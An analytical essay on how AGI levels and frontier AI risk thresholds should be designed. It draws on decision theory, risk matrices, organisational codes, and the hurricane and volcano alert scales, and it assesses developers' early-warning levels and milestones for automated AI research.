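Suppose a developer's model is dangerous in either cybersecurity or biology, with equal probability. Safeguards against each danger cost $1 million, and releasing the model without the right ones would cost $10 million on average. If the developer knows which danger it faces, it pays $1 million. If it knows only that the model is dangerous, its expected cost is $2 million with both sets of safeguards, $6 million with one, and $10 million with neither. Installing both is the cheapest of these options, so knowing which danger it faces would save the developer $1 million.

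The value of knowing the domain depends on the safeguards. If the biological safeguards cost $5 million, knowing the domain would save $3 million on average. It would save nothing if a single safeguard dealt with both dangers, as better protection of the model's weights might.

More generally, the value of a set of categories to a decision-maker is

*V* = Σ *p*(*c*) × max over *a* of E[*u*(*a*, *x*) | *c*],

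where *p*(*c*) is the probability of category *c*, *x* is the model's true profile, and *u*(*a*, *x*) measures how well action *a* turns out for that profile. Splitting a category in two can't lower *V*, because the decision-maker can always take the same action in both halves. It raises *V* only if the best action differs between them.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a much broader version of this. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) counts one experiment as more informative than another if, whatever the decision, anyone who can keep their expected losses to some level with the second can also do so with the first. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that every rational decision-maker does at least as well with signal A as with signal B exactly when someone could produce B from A by adding randomness. Merging categories is a simple case that needs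 no randomness. Anyone who has a model's full profile can work out its merged grade, but not the reverse. Merging therefore never helps a person who can use the finer categories freely.

In practice, using finer categories means running tests to sort models into them, interpreting the results, and getting people who rely on each other's ratings to agree on what the categories mean. In the example above, if testing whether the model was dangerous in cybersecurity or in biology cost $3 million, the developer would do better to skip the tests and install both sets of safeguards.

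Blackwell's result also leaves many pairs of scales unranked. For example, nobody can work out a model's AGI level from OpenAI's three risk ratings, or the ratings from the level. An employer who wants to automate office work would probably learn more from the level, and a biosecurity official would learn more from the ratings. The theorem shows what people lose when they compress a risk profile into one grade, but it doesn't show that a risk profile is a better AGI scale.

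### Fitting 27 profiles into six levels

OpenAI's three domains, each with three possible results, allow 27 profiles. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If all 27 profiles were equally likely, identifying one would take log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. A scale with six levels can carry at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. At least one level must cover five or more profiles, since 27 divided by 6 is 4.5.

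The real loss is probably smaller, because abilities tend to rise together and some profiles are much more likely than others. Counting bits also treats every distinction as equally important. Looking at which safeguards a model would get is more useful.

Suppose one model is Critical only in cybersecurity and another only in biology, and each is below High in the other two domains. A developer wants to give each model an overall grade and apply that grade's safeguards in all three domains, since the grade doesn't show which domain is dangerous. If below High counts as 0, High as 1 and Critical as 2, there are three obvious ways to calculate the grade.

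| Rule | Grade for both models | Unnecessary safeguards | Missing safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest domain | Critical | Critical-level protections in the two domains where the model isn't dangerous | None |
| Lowest domain | Below High | None | All protections in the dangerous domain |
| Average, rounded | High (2/3 rounds to 1) | High-level protections in the two domains where the model isn't dangerous | The extra protections for Critical in the dangerous domain |

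Under the first rule, the cyber model would refuse a biology student's questions about viruses even though it adds no special biological risk. Under the second, the developer would release the model without cyber safeguards even though it can break into well-defended systems. Averaging would make the safeguards too strict for biology and too weak for cyber. It also gives the cyber model the same grade as a model that is High in two domains and below High in the third, even though the two need different protections.

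These two models aren't unusual. The highest-domain rule grades 19 of the 27 profiles as Critical, and the lowest-domain rule grades 19 as below High. Any rule that applies the same tier of safeguards in every domain is exactly right for only three profiles, those with the same result in all three domains. Even if a designer wrote a different package of safeguards for each of six levels, at least 21 of the 27 profiles would get the wrong package if every profile needs its own.

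The highest-domain rule at least errs towards caution, and Anthropic's original safety levels worked roughly this way. The rule is sensible when safeguards are cheap, as in the $2 million example, but expensive safeguards strengthen the incentive to grade a model too low.

Engineers have run into a similar problem with risk matrices, the coloured grids that combine the likelihood and severity of an accident. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can put risks in the wrong order, and that typical matrices may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of his examples, about environmental damage from leaking fuel.

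A risk matrix can give a higher rating to the hazard with the smaller expected loss. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood at 50% and damage at $50 million, and rate a hazard Low if it is below both lines and Medium if it is above one. A hazard with a 40% chance of causing $35 million in damage is then Low, with an expected loss of $14 million. A hazard with a 10% chance of causing $65 million in damage is Medium, with an expected loss of only $6.5 million. Cox found that matrices do worst when the more likely hazards tend to be the less severe ones, and that in such cases they can be worse than choosing at random.

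An overall AI grade would also work worst for uneven models, such as one that is excellent at hacking and poor at biology. But a risk matrix can be checked against expected loss, which combines likelihood and severity. An overall AI grade has no equivalent check, because cyber and biological ability have no agreed common unit.

### Shared words and specialised words

Blackwell considered a single decision-maker, while the economists Crémer, Garicano and Prat studied several groups that have to talk to each other and can learn only a limited number of words. Their paper, *Codes in Organizations* (2005), was later published in a revised version as *Language and the Theory of the Firm* (2007).

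They start with a salesman who describes a client's needs to an engineer. Each word covers a set of possible needs, and the more it covers, the longer the engineer spends working out what the client wants. One of their examples is an interior decorator who phones a craftsman about a door knob. The decorator can't convey everything the client said, so the craftsman loads his van with every knob that fits the description. If word *k* comes up with probability *p*ₖ and covers *n*ₖ needs, the expected cost of using the code is

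*D* = Σ *p*ₖ × *d*(*n*ₖ),

where *d* rises with the number of needs. The best code has precise words for common needs and vague words for rare ones.

Now suppose the firm has two services with different kinds of client. Each service could have its own code, with a vocabulary that fits its clients. A common code would fit both groups less well, but it would let one service take the other's overflow. Crémer and colleagues find that a common code works better when the services often need to help each other, when their clients are similar, and when it is easy to clear up a vague message.

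The choice can be close, as a numerical example shows. Each service can handle one client per period, and has a 25% chance of getting no client and a 25% chance of getting two. A service on its own serves an average of 0.75 clients per period, which rises to about 0.81 if the services share clients. In the table below, each client brings in 1 unit of revenue, clearing up vagueness costs 1.5, and the difference between the two groups of clients ranges from 0 to 1.

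| Difference between the two groups of clients | Profit per service, common code | Profit per service, separate codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.203 | 0.196 |
| 0.8 | 0.203 | 0.208 |

The common code wins until the difference reaches about 0.68, and separate codes win after that.

Separate thresholds fairly clearly suit biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists better than a shared scale of danger, because the two groups look for different things and rarely take over each other's work. A government office that has to follow every danger at every company has more use for a shared scale, because it needs to compare results that specialists produced separately.

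A firm can also keep separate codes and hire a translator, and Crémer and colleagues explain one of managers' roles this way. In AI, the people who summarise system cards do some of this translation. OpenAI's regulatory framework is also partly a translation for officials in Europe and California.

Using the same word differently can be worse than having no shared word. Crémer and colleagues describe an accident on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed everyone on board. An order barred all "aircraft" from the area until the fighters had checked it for enemy radar. The Air Force counted helicopters as aircraft and the Army didn't, so the fighter pilots expected no American helicopters there and the helicopter crews didn't think they were breaking the order. The two services also gave nearly opposite meanings to the abbreviation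 AOR ("area of responsibility").

Microsoft had a milder form of the problem in the 1990s. Each business unit reported its finances in its own way, and the company had eighteen databases about its staff. When Microsoft imposed common systems, managers could understand each other's figures without going through headquarters. The head of the German business resisted at first because his system captured details of the German market that a common one would lose.

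This theory is more useful for deciding who should share a scale than for deciding how many levels it should have. Crémer and colleagues assume a fixed limit on the number of words people can learn, and they deliberately leave aside how much effort to put into learning more.

### Hurricanes: one number for the wind

American hurricane forecasters have faced this choice too. The engineer Herbert Saffir and Robert Simpson, a director of the National Hurricane Center, devised a scale that sorts hurricanes into five categories. For decades, each category included both a wind speed and an expected range of storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm causes, so people who knew a hurricane's category could think they knew about both dangers.

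A hurricane's category number often did not match its storm surge. Weather Underground, a weather service, gives the example of Hurricane Ike, which had the winds of a strong Category 2 storm but the surge of a strong Category 3. Parts of the Louisiana coast had surges of more than ten feet without any hurricane-force winds. In *NOAA National Weather Service to Use New Hurricane Wind Scale* (2010), Al Goodman, a flood official in Mississippi, cites Hurricane Katrina, which hit the Gulf Coast with Category 3 winds but a surge that matched a higher category.

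The National Weather Service (2009) concluded that the hurricane scale's storm surge ranges were "frequently incorrect" and could mislead people deciding how to prepare, so it removed them as an experiment that year. Its parent agency, NOAA (2010), adopted the change for the following season and kept the five categories and their wind speeds.

Chris Landsea of the hurricane center told CBS News that a separate surge scale was impractical because surge also depends on a storm's size and speed and on the shape of the coast and sea floor. An identical storm would cause a much greater surge on Florida's Gulf coast than on its Atlantic coast, according to the National Hurricane Center (2012), so no single surge number could describe the storm everywhere. Instead, the center developed a flood map and a warning for places that should expect life-threatening surge. The warning became a regular product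 in 2017.

Others had proposed more elaborate scales that combined wind with surge or the storm's size. The National Hurricane Center rejected these because they "tell users nothing about which hazard(s) are threatening them" and give no guidance on how to respond. A family in a sturdy house far from the sea and a family in a beach bungalow may need to do opposite things in the same storm. These combined scales have the same weakness as the averaged AI grade.

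The forecasters therefore kept the five levels and added a separate domain for storm surge. It needed only one threshold, because the main question is whether the water could kill you where you are. The case is persuasive about the physics, since the old surge figures were inaccurate, but it offers less evidence about how the public understood the categories. The National Hurricane Center worked with communication and social science experts on the new products, but its statement gives a professional judgement about what helps people, without figures on how many had misread a category. The Center also urges people to follow evacuation orders whatever the category, which suggests that its forecasters expected people to keep relying on the single number.

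### Two alert codes for one volcano

Volcanologists began with an alert code for airlines and later added a second code. In December 1989 a Boeing 747 flew into ash from Redoubt Volcano in Alaska, lost power in all four engines, and fell more than 3.5 kilometres before the crew restarted them. The Alaska Volcano Observatory needed a quick way to warn airlines, and in February 1990 it introduced a four-colour code, from Green for a quiet volcano to Red for a major ash eruption.

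The scientist in charge presented the four-colour code to about 30 colleagues, including specialists in earthquakes, mudflows and ash. In an email quoted by Fearnley and Beaven (2018) in *Volcano alert level systems*, he said the scheme "almost immediately ballooned to a 6 x 6 matrix" to satisfy them all. After the meeting he went back to the four colours. The matrix might have described a volcano better, but pilots had no use for most of its 36 cells.

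Guffanti and Miller (2013), in *A volcanic activity alert-level system for aviation*, explain that the designers deliberately left out geological details that pilots and dispatchers didn't need. The designers also used one level, Orange, for both a volcano that is increasingly likely to erupt and one that is already erupting with little or no ash, because the right response to either is to watch closely for a change.

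Although the two states called for the same general vigilance, merging them could still mislead pilots. Fearnley and Beaven describe a commercial pilot, used to Alaskan volcanoes, who flew to Hawaii while Kilauea was at Orange. From experience, he expected a restless volcano that might soon throw out ash, and a diversion or further warnings on arrival. Nothing happened and he landed normally. Kilauea had been erupting all along, but its plume was so small that only low flights close to the volcano had to avoid it.

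A code for pilots could also mislead people on the ground. During an eruption of Mount Spurr in 1992, the observatory lowered its alert colour from Red to Orange when the explosions stopped. This was right for aviation, but ash kept falling on Anchorage for another three hours, and the change confused people there.

In 2006 the US Geological Survey introduced a two-part system at all its volcano observatories. It kept the colours for aviation and added four terms for people on the ground: Normal, Advisory, Watch and Warning. *U.S. Geological Survey’s Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) explains how the two ratings can differ. Lava that threatens a town but produces little ash could be rated Warning for people on the ground and Orange for aviation. A huge ash cloud that doesn't drift over inhabited areas could be rated Watch and Red.

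Two codes with four steps each could give 16 combinations, but USGS uses only six:

| Alert for people on the ground | Aviation colour |
|---|---|
| Normal | Green |
| Advisory | Yellow |
| Watch | Orange |
| Warning | Orange |
| Watch | Red |
| Warning | Red |

Google DeepMind's AGI scale also has six levels, so the two systems can carry the same amount of information. But the volcano system doesn't rank all six results. Warning with Orange is worse for the town and Watch with Red is worse for the airline, and nobody has to decide which is worse overall. The terms and colours always match at the two lowest steps. The designers let them differ only at the top, where the difference between the audiences affects what people should do.

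USGS also has an "unassigned" status for volcanoes with too few instruments to confirm that they are quiet. AI developers could use a similar status, because a reader who sees no cyber rating for a model may assume that the model is harmless, when its developer may not have tested it or may not have a cyber threshold.

It is harder to judge how well the volcano system works. Guffanti and Miller note that American aviation authorities have built the colours into their procedures and issue notices to pilots at Orange and Red, but that nobody had formally surveyed users. Fearnley and Beaven draw on 93 interviews with scientists and users, conducted between 2007 and 2009. Scientists mostly treated an alert level as a summary of what the volcano was doing, while users took it as a measure of how urgently they needed to pay attention. Both groups found the levels useful as a prompt to pick up the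 phone. One Alaskan scientist objected to reducing risk, hazard and activity to a number, saying "you can't just project a ten-dimensional problem down to one dimension" and keep its complexity.

Several volcano observatories have added separate alerts for gas, mudflows or other hazards that the main levels leave out. In *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)*, Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues found that the national standard of 2006 came about more because of social, political and economic factors than local scientific needs, and that it was hard to fit to different volcanoes and communities. They recommended making the standard more flexible rather than abandoning it.

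For the volcano Popocatépetl, Mexico uses a seven-level scale for emergency managers and groups those levels into three colours for the public (green, yellow and red). The two groups don't have to share one scale, but officials have to explain why the official alert can change while the public colour doesn't.

### "Critical" also fits in a headline

The choice between a simple scale and a detailed one may be less stark than it seems. The broadcaster CNA put GPT-6 Cyber's "Critical" rating in its headline in November 2026, and Help Net Security had done much the same with Astra in August. Journalists evidently had no trouble communicating a threshold in one domain. "Critical in cybersecurity" is about as short as "level 3 of 5" and also names the danger.

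Separate thresholds can also be useful to people who aren't experts. They don't have to memorise the whole list, because the news usually concerns one threshold at a time. Similarly, a resident can act on a storm surge warning without knowing anything about the wind scale.

But a rating that is easy to repeat can still be misunderstood. "Critical" sounds like an emergency, so a reader could reasonably think that OpenAI had released something it considered unsafe, or that a model with no such headline was safer. Someone also has to choose which rating to report. A headline about a model's cybersecurity rating leaves out that the model is also High in biology, and a developer can lead its own announcement with the most flattering rating.

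The difficulty therefore depends less on whether a scale is general or specific than on how many results a person has to keep in mind at once. One domain is easy to follow, but comparing three domains across three companies is beyond most readers, and probably beyond many officials.

### The price of a long list

Developers have to test models against each threshold and update the tests as models improve. More thresholds also produce more false alarms. Suppose each threshold has one test with a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors are independent. With six thresholds, about 26% of harmless models would trigger at least one false alarm. With 20, about 64% would. Developers could require stronger evidence before a test flags a model, but then they would miss dangerous models more often.

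Dangers can also combine. OpenAI warns about the combination of hacking skill and long-range autonomy, for example. The number of pairs to check grows from three with three domains to 36 with nine. Developers won't study all 36 with equal care, so they would have to choose which combinations matter, and they could choose badly.

Adding thresholds also leaves reviewers less attention for each one. If a safety committee has three hours to review a model before release, it can spend half an hour on each of six thresholds, or nine minutes on each of 20. Some thresholds take no time because the model is far from reaching them, but each of the others leaves less time for the one that matters most. Reviewers can also easily miss one worrying result in a table with 19 reassuring ones.

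For outsiders, the main drawback of detailed thresholds is that they make companies hard to compare. The three companies' lists cover different dangers, and the same term can mean different things. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, and "Critical" is the higher one. Google has only one, also called "critical", which a model can reach just by giving people enough help with attacks. The same model could plausibly be "critical" at Google and only "High" at OpenAI.

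A shared list would help regulators and the public more than it would help a company that rewrites its tests to match it. Crémer and colleagues find that groups tend to invest too little in a common code because much of the benefit goes to others. They also find that a common code tends to suit whoever adopts it first. OpenAI could gain that advantage if shared benchmarks were based on perplexity, as it proposes.

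## Would extra levels make an AGI scale more useful?

Morris and colleagues put the leading chatbots of 2023 at Emerging on Google DeepMind's AGI scale. A system at that grade can improve enormously before it reaches the next one, Competent.

There is no agreed way to tell whether the models of 2026 have reached the Competent level. Morris and colleagues published the scale without a benchmark and left open whether some abilities, such as learning new skills, should be required. GPT-6 Astra might beat the median skilled adult at most office tasks and still count as Emerging to someone who thinks a Competent system has to keep learning on the job. Adding a level at the 25th percentile wouldn't settle that disagreement, because placing a model there would require the same tests that are missing now.

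OpenAI has moved up its five-stage scale faster. It put itself at stage 1 in 2024, and by September 2026 it claimed to have a system that could do research tasks lasting days, which arguably fits stage 3, agents. But neither scale measures how far a system has progressed within its current stage. People who want to know that have mostly kept the broad levels and added their own milestones.

### Milestones that people can forecast

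A forecast about a broad level is hard to check. In March 2025 Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI", with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner in most disciplines, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a sceptical forecaster first had to work out what would count as the prediction coming true.

OpenAI chose narrower goals. The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher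 a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The intern milestone let outsiders check OpenAI's schedule 18 months before the second goal was due. It also separates doing assigned research from running a research programme more clearly than the vague labels "agents" and "innovators" do. But its definition has no pass mark. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. That is compatible with working "under human direction", but a stricter assessor could have refused to call the system an intern.

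Anthropic's former threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work differed from OpenAI's intern, although the two sound similar. OpenAI's intern has to do assigned tasks with some help, whereas Anthropic's threshold required a model that could replace the researcher, so a model could easily pass one and fail the other. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, because its models had already passed most of its autonomy tests.

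The forecasting website Metaculus has tried to leave less to judgement. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires one system that can pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn an old video game called Montezuma's Revenge. A separate question about the "first general AI system" has stricter criteria, including a harder Turing test and the ability to assemble a model car. Forecasters can give a date for each, which shows how much time they expect between the two. But such exact criteria become outdated. A system could do a researcher's job while the weaker question stayed open because nobody had tested the system on Montezuma's Revenge.

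The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses an "automated coder" as a milestone on the way to fully automated AI research. An automated coder could take over all the coding at a company developing AGI. Forecasters can use existing measurements to estimate when this milestone will be reached. *AI 2027* extrapolated METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete to predict when a "superhuman coder", an earlier version of the milestone, would arrive. There is no comparable trend line for "innovators".

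*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes levels based on how much AI speeds up research labour, so that a "3x AI" triples it. Any multiple can be a level, so nobody has to decide how many there should be. But the multiple is difficult to measure, even with good access. Much of the internal evidence METR saw for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about it. Readers can't easily form their own view, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

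### Six levels for each of sixty tasks

Rating individual tasks is another way to show progress between the broad levels. Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) divides the work of an AI company's researchers into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, people don't use AI for the task. At 3, AI does large parts of it under close direction. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it works with little or no human involvement.

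Epoch's scale has six levels, like Google DeepMind's, and its detail comes from applying those levels sixty times. Epoch split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, so monitoring a training run and deciding whether to scale up a new method get separate ratings.

Anthropic adopted the levels for its index of research automation, described in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026 (level 4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. At level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI would have to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

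If Anthropic had to give its whole research operation one grade, based on the level most of the work reaches, the grade in August would have been 3. It would stay at 3 while the share of work led by Claude rose from 26% to 50%, then jump to 4. The percentages show this change as it happens, without an extra level.

They are still hard to verify. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-produced work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Epoch calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures.

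OpenAI has also used Epoch's list. It sorted the text its coding agents produced into Epoch's six categories of research work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of it. Readers can't compare this result with the other company's, which measures how independently AI works rather than what kind of work it does.

A score of 100% at level 5 might not be the right endpoint either. Epoch points out that AIs may never need to write summary memos, for example, if they have better ways of communicating with each other. Research could also speed up dramatically before every task is automated.

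### A percentage score for AGI

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) score AI systems from 0% to 100% instead of assigning them levels. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains, worth 10 points each. They took these domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's results on many mental tests correlate.

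| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The total shows that GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4, and the rows show which abilities improved. A third of the 30-point gain came from handling images and sound. None came from long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience, where both models scored zero. That zero would matter more than the total to someone choosing an assistant for a project lasting months.

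Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90% overall and have no long-term memory storage, which they compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the score. They accept that other weights would be reasonable and that different people might grade the same system differently.

The weights given to each domain can affect a score more than any change in the system. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory of intelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues but keeps only five domains. Half of its generality score comes from sensorimotor ability, and the other half is the average of four cognitive domains. A system with perfect cognitive results and no body would get 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, so they could give the same system 100%.

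The method of combining domain scores also affects the result. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a response to the ten-domain score, points out that the total is a plain average, so a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. One alternative is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, which is zero if any score is zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0%, and this measure would have stayed unchanged for longer than any AGI level.

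A score of 57% also doesn't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI in time or effort, because the missing points include long-term memory storage, where there had been no measurable progress. In 2023, Morris and colleagues warned that psychological tests designed for people might not measure the same thing in computers. A person who can repeat a long list of digits probably has a good working memory in other situations, but that may not be true of a language model.

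A profile also needs regular updating, which takes more work than updating one grade. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses scores from Hendrycks and colleagues' table, but it suggests a shorter profile. It puts five of the domains under accumulated knowledge and three under fluid ability, the kind used on unfamiliar problems, and assigns vision and hearing to neither. Averaging the scores above within each group gives GPT-5 66% for accumulated knowledge and 47% for fluid ability, compared with 44% and 17% for GPT-4. Two numbers are easier to remember than ten, and they show a larger gain in fluid ability, but they hide the zero for memory storage.

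Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy of cognitive abilities likewise adds domains, where the company could have added a seventh level.

### One more level on the way to a week's work

Task length shows more exactly what an extra level can do. METR's best-known figure is the length of task, in a skilled person's time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Suppose that length doubles every four months, close to recent estimates for software tasks. The time needed to get from tasks of length *a* to tasks of length *b* is

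months = 4 × log₂(*b*/*a*).

Going from one hour to 40 hours, a working week, takes 5.3 doublings, or about 21 months. A scale with levels only at one and 40 hours would show no change during that time. With an extra level at eight hours, a working day, the scale would show a change after 12 months and another about nine months later.

| Extra level | Months from one hour | Further months to 40 hours |
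|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 8 | 13 |
| 8 hours | 12 | 9 |
| 20 hours | 17 | 4 |

Under steady doubling, systems reach a little over six hours midway through the wait. They reach twenty hours, which looks like the natural halfway point, late in the wait. If designers space levels evenly in hours, systems will pass the later ones in quick succession.

The eight-hour level is useful because it matches a change in how people might work. Someone might give an AI a task in the morning and check the result in the evening. But at a 50% success rate, the AI would fail half of these tasks, so a manager might prefer to wait until it succeeds 80% of the time.

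A further level at 20 or 30 hours would be hard to measure, because METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is at the upper end of what those tasks can measure. In the example, models reach 16 hours after 16 months. Longer tasks would help more than extra levels, because without them METR couldn't reliably follow the last five months of the wait or tell when models reached 40 hours.

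Error limits how many levels are useful, even within the measurable range. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a model measured at eight hours might really be at four or 16 hours. If a scale had a level at every doubling, testers often wouldn't know which of three levels a model had reached.

Epoch adds that METR's tasks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects with no clear criterion for success. OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks come from its researchers' real work, but people steered the AI in many of the successes. Anyone using "eight-hour tasks" as a level would therefore first need to define the term precisely.

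### When an extra level helps

The systems on either side of a new level should differ in a way that matters to somebody. The eight-hour level matters to a manager deciding how often to check an AI's work. The "research intern" level matters to people who follow AI research, since an AI that carries out researchers' ideas needs different supervision from one that chooses its own. A level at the 75th percentile of general ability probably doesn't matter to anyone.

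Most systems should also pass the levels in the same order. This is easy to arrange when each level includes everything the previous one required. For example, a model that can do most of a task from a general request can normally also do large parts of it under close direction. Levels of general ability are much harder to order this way. If a designer had added "learns from experience" as a level between chatbots and reasoners, GPT-5 would have remained below that level despite a perfect score in mathematics.

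The same difficulty arises within a single domain. The OECD's language scale combines six dimensions, including the number of languages a system knows, its ability to reason and its ability to learn. An extra level between two existing ones would have to specify how advanced a system must be on each of the six.

Hendrycks and colleagues define several types of AI alongside AGI without putting them all in one order. These include "Pandemic AI", which can create new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, "Cyberwarfare AI", which can attack critical infrastructure, and "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research without people. They say that some of these types could arrive before or after AGI. Making them extra levels of an AGI scale would fix their order by definition, even though that order is still an open question.

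Assessors also need to agree on when a system has reached the level, and most of the new milestones are weakest here. Metaculus's criteria are the easiest to agree on because they are concrete, though they may measure the wrong things. OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen more relevant milestones but mostly assess their own progress. After a workshop on automated AI research, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that the existing evidence was insufficient to track this automation and that better indicators were needed.

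Extra levels therefore make much more sense for automated AI research than for general ability. An intern level in AI research has a clear purpose and a natural place in the order. That level would be more useful if OpenAI published a required success rate and a limit on human help, and let an outside group check both before declaring the next milestone met.

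## Do early-warning levels make risk thresholds work better?

Within a single risk domain, it is usually clear where an extra level belongs. A model that can break into well-defended systems on its own can normally help a human attacker with an easier target, so testers should see the lesser ability first. Several developers have set levels below their capability thresholds to give themselves time to act. These levels work in quite different ways, and OpenAI has removed some of its own.

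### Five kinds of early warning

Google's policy sets alert thresholds, which are results such as test scores, "marginally earlier" than its Critical Capability Levels. Google assesses models only at intervals, so it wants the alert to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risks are acceptable, it may just move the alert threshold.

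A Tracked Capability Level concerns a smaller harm than a critical level does. The tracked level for weapons covers help that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. Once a model reaches a tracked level, Google has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, and it can release the model widely only if its internal reviewers accept that risk. At a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, and it recommends a specific level of security, which it doesn't do for tracked levels.

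Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a checkpoint for autonomy, defined as the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The checkpoint prompted more testing and preparation. By the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to be close to meeting its ASL-3 security standard and to have threat models ready for more capable systems.

OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is both a capability threshold and a milestone for investing in the safety research, operations and security that OpenAI will need before any model reaches the Critical level.

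The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, sets a yellow line below a red line. A developer can release a model normally if it stays below the yellow line. If the model falls between the lines, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control the release. If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

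### What makes a warning useful

A warning level must meet three conditions to be useful. Reaching it must change what someone does. Testers must be able to measure it separately from the threshold above it, or they will report both at the same time. It must also come early enough for the developer to respond. If safeguards take three months to build, a warning one month before the threshold leaves the developer two months short.

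The time a warning gives depends on how fast models improve and how often the developer tests them. Take an imaginary threshold at cyber tasks that would occupy an expert for 40 hours, and suppose the length of task that models can complete doubles every *D* months. If the warning line is at *a* hours, the threshold is at *c* hours, and the developer tests every *T* months, the shortest warning it can get is

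*D* × log₂(*c*/*a*) − *T* months.

The developer loses *T* months in the worst case because models might pass the warning line just after a test. With a test every three months, the results are:

| Warning line | Shortest warning if ability doubles every 4 months | Shortest warning if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 9 months | 3 months |
| 10 hours | 5 months | 1 month |
| 20 hours | 1 month | None |

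When progress becomes twice as fast, the warning from the 10-hour line shrinks from five months to one. At the 20-hour line, models could pass both lines between two tests. Google allows for this by testing more often or adjusting its alerts if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer too small. But the formula assumes smooth progress, and developers release models in jumps, so a new model can pass both lines at once however carefully the developer has placed them.

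Measurement error is another reason to set the line low, since a model may already be closer to the threshold than its score suggests.

False alarms are a reason to set the warning level higher. Suppose precautions cost $2 million, and save $10 million if a model then crosses the threshold before the developer would otherwise have been ready. Acting on warnings pays off if such a crossing follows more than one warning in five. A developer can therefore gain from a warning system even if most of its warnings are false alarms, but a very low warning level will produce too many false alarms.

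### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels in each risk domain: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI hoped that tracking gradations of risk would let it "get in front of escalating threats" and choose more tailored safeguards. In the weapons domain, a Low model was about as useful as a textbook or search engine, while a Medium model gave existing experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. In cybersecurity, a model reached Medium if it made attackers much more productive, for example by more than halving the time key tasks took.

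OpenAI's main rules used only two of the three dividing lines between its four risk levels. The company could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop a model further only if that risk was High or below. Neither rule distinguished Low from Medium.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" and kept the two thresholds that required it to act. It said the dropped levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", which is a good reason to remove them under the first part of the test.

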